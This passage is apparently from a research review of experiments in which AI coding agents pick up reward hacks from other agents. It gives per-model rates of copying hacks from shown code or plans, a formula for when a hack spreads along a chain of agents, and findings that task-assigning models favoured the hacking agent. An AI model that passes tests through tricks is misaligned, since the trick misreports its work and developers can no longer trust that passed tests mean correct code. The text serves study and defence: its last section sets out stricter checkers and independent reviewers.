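Hu and colleagues also tested whether agents pick up reward hacks from one another. They took two of the models that had learned to trick the test program and let them work with agents that hadn't. They counted a submission as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the weak test program and failed a stricter one that the trick couldn't affect. In one experiment, the new agent saw ten earlier submissions by the hacking agent. In another, it received a plan from the hacking agent, and both agents could revise their work after feedback.

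| New agent | Submissions with a hack after seeing code (%) | Problems with a hack after following plans (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 10.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9 | 24.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 40.9 |

The hacking agent here was a 14-billion-parameter model, smaller than all the open models in the table. With a planner that hadn't learned to hack, at most 1% of problems ended with a hack. Agents with low rates in the first column can still hack under other conditions. Llama never copied the trick from code but often carried it out when a plan called for it. GPT-5.5 rarely used it at first, but did so about a quarter of the time after its first attempt failed and it received feedback.

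Hu and colleagues derive a condition for a hack to spread along a chain in which each agent learns from the passing submissions of the one before. When hacks are rare, their share multiplies at each link by

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0},$$

where $k$ is the number of submissions the agent sees, $\theta_1$ is the probability that it uses the hack when exactly one of them contains it, and $u_0$ is its success rate when none does. Suppose an agent sees five submissions and copies a single hack 10% of the time. If it solves 90% of its tasks honestly, $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.56 and the hack dies out. If it solves 30%, $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.67 and the hack spreads. On hard tasks, one hack grew more common along a chain of Gemini agents even after the original hacking agent had left, and the comments justifying it became more persuasive.

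These new agents changed their behaviour without any update to their weights. The effect could be stronger in a team that is still training. An agent that copies a hack from a teammate produces it more often, which raises its exposure in Lyu and colleagues' sense, and the reward can then reinforce the hack in the agent's own weights. A model that assigns tasks to agents could speed this up. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, several such models picked the hacking agent more often than its honest version because its record of passed tests looked better.

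A failure attributor doesn't protect against this kind of hack, because a run counts as a success if the checker accepts its result, and the attributor only examines failures. Giving the verified result the most weight only works if the checker is sound, so a developer should recheck a sample of successful runs with a stricter one.

Where no stricter checker exists, another model can review the work. Hu and colleagues found that separate reviewers blocked most hacks, and that asking the programming agent to review its own code also reduced hacking. Most reviewers let more hacks through when they could see that the code had passed the tests, so a developer should withhold that result. The strictest reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions. If training treated those rejections as failures, the attributor would have to blame a step in a run where no step was at fault.
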